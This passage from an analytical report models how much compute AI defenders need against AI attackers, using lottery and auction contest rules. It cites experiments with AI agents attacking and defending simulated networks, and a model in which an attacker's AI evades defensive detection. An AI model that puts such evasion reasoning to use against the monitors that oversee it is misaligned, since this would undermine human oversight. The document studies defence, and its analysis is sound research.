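This result shows that a stronger fixed defence did not stop the newest models, but it gives no estimate of r, because a success rate of 0% or 100% has no measurable slope. It also suggests that counting a budget in chips or tokens leaves out differences between models, since the same amount of compute can be useless with one model and sufficient with its successor.

### Measurements of defence

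Evidence on how defence improves with compute is much more limited. Kassianik and colleagues also gave models 31 questions about records of past intrusions, a large part of security analysts' work. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. But its tool use rose by only 11%, so it may have left much of the extra budget unspent. The questions are also public, and some models could answer many of them without looking at the records.

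In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI agents defended simulated networks of 6 and 30 machines against an AI attacker in sessions of up to an hour. Two defending models prevented the same percentage of captures under every strategy, although one cost far more to run. This comparison between models doesn't show what either would have achieved with a larger budget.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports contests in which AI agents attacked and defended at the same time. The defending agents patched flaws 54.3% of the time, and the attacking agents gained initial access 28.3% of the time. The defenders' lead disappeared once the scoring accounted for operational constraints, such as keeping the service available.

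Estimating r would require systematically varying both sides' compute on the same target. None of these experiments does that, so they can't settle whether the lottery rule or the auction rule better describes AI systems.

### When an attacking unit is worth more

The shares in the first table apply when a unit of compute is equally useful to both sides. If each attacking unit is worth w defending units, the defender's effective advantage is R/w, so the defender needs w times as much compute as before. The table shows the share of compute the defender needs for three values of w.

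| Goal and rule | w = 1/3 | w = 1 | w = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold 90 of 100, auction rule, hidden allocation | 62.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| Hold 90 of 100, lottery rule | 75.0% | 90.0% | 96.4% |
| Hold all 100 with 90% probability, lottery rule | 99.68% | 99.89% | 99.96% |

With w = 3, the defender's effective advantage in the running example falls from 5 to 5/3. The number of targets the defender holds falls from 90 to 70 under the auction rule, and from 83.3 to 62.5 under the lottery rule. An error of this size in w matters more than the choice between the two rules.

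Nobody has a reliable figure for w. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. One reason to expect w above 1 is that operators of critical systems, unlike attackers, need assurance that an AI tool is reliable before they adopt it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that if AI strongly favours offence, defence may be infeasible even for those with better models running at a larger scale.

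The value of w may also depend on how much each side spends. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models a breach as a contest of the lottery type in which the attacker's AI does two things. It strengthens the attack, and it makes the defender's AI less effective, for example by finding ways to evade detection. The attacker's odds of a breach are proportional to

h(a) / (1 + δ(a) × d × s),

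where a and d are the two sides' investments, h rises with a, δ falls with a, and s measures how useful the defender's information is. In the form of δ that Bono uses for illustration, growth in the attacker's investment eventually cancels proportional growth in the defender's, while h keeps rising. Once both budgets are large, doubling them therefore raises the attacker's odds. This is the opposite of what Garfinkel and Dafoe's models predict at high investment, because Bono's defender never runs out of attacks to worry about.

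### When compute can't move between targets

In allocation games, each side can send any unit to any target. But a company's compute may protect only its own systems, and many organisations will be slow to adopt AI defences. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) considers such organisations, whose attackers adopt AI faster than they do.

Suppose that 250 of the defender's 500 units can protect only 20 of the 100 targets. Each of those 20 gets 12.5 units, and the other 250 units cover the remaining 80 targets. An attacker with 100 units that can go anywhere should ignore the 20 strong targets, so that it faces 2.5 times its own units instead of 5 times. Under the lottery rule, it puts 1.25 units on each of the 80 targets and takes 22.9 of them on average, compared with 16.7 if the defender could spread all its units evenly. Under the auction rule, it takes 16 instead of 10.

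Defenders can do some work once and use it everywhere. For example, a repair to widely used software protects every organisation that installs it. Bono finds that if threat information from each point of attack fully informs detection at all the others, the relative effectiveness of attack and defence no longer depends on the number of points. Without any sharing, a defender who spreads a fixed investment over more and more points ends up with almost no protection at each.

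Aligned systems could need much less compute if their defenses protected many targets at once. If every defending unit protected all 100 targets, like the infrastructure investments described earlier, the share of total compute needed to hold them all with 90% probability under the lottery rule would fall from 99.9% to 90.5%. But attackers can reuse their work too. If every attacking unit also counted on all 100 targets, and the outcomes on different targets remained independent, the defender would again need 99.9%.
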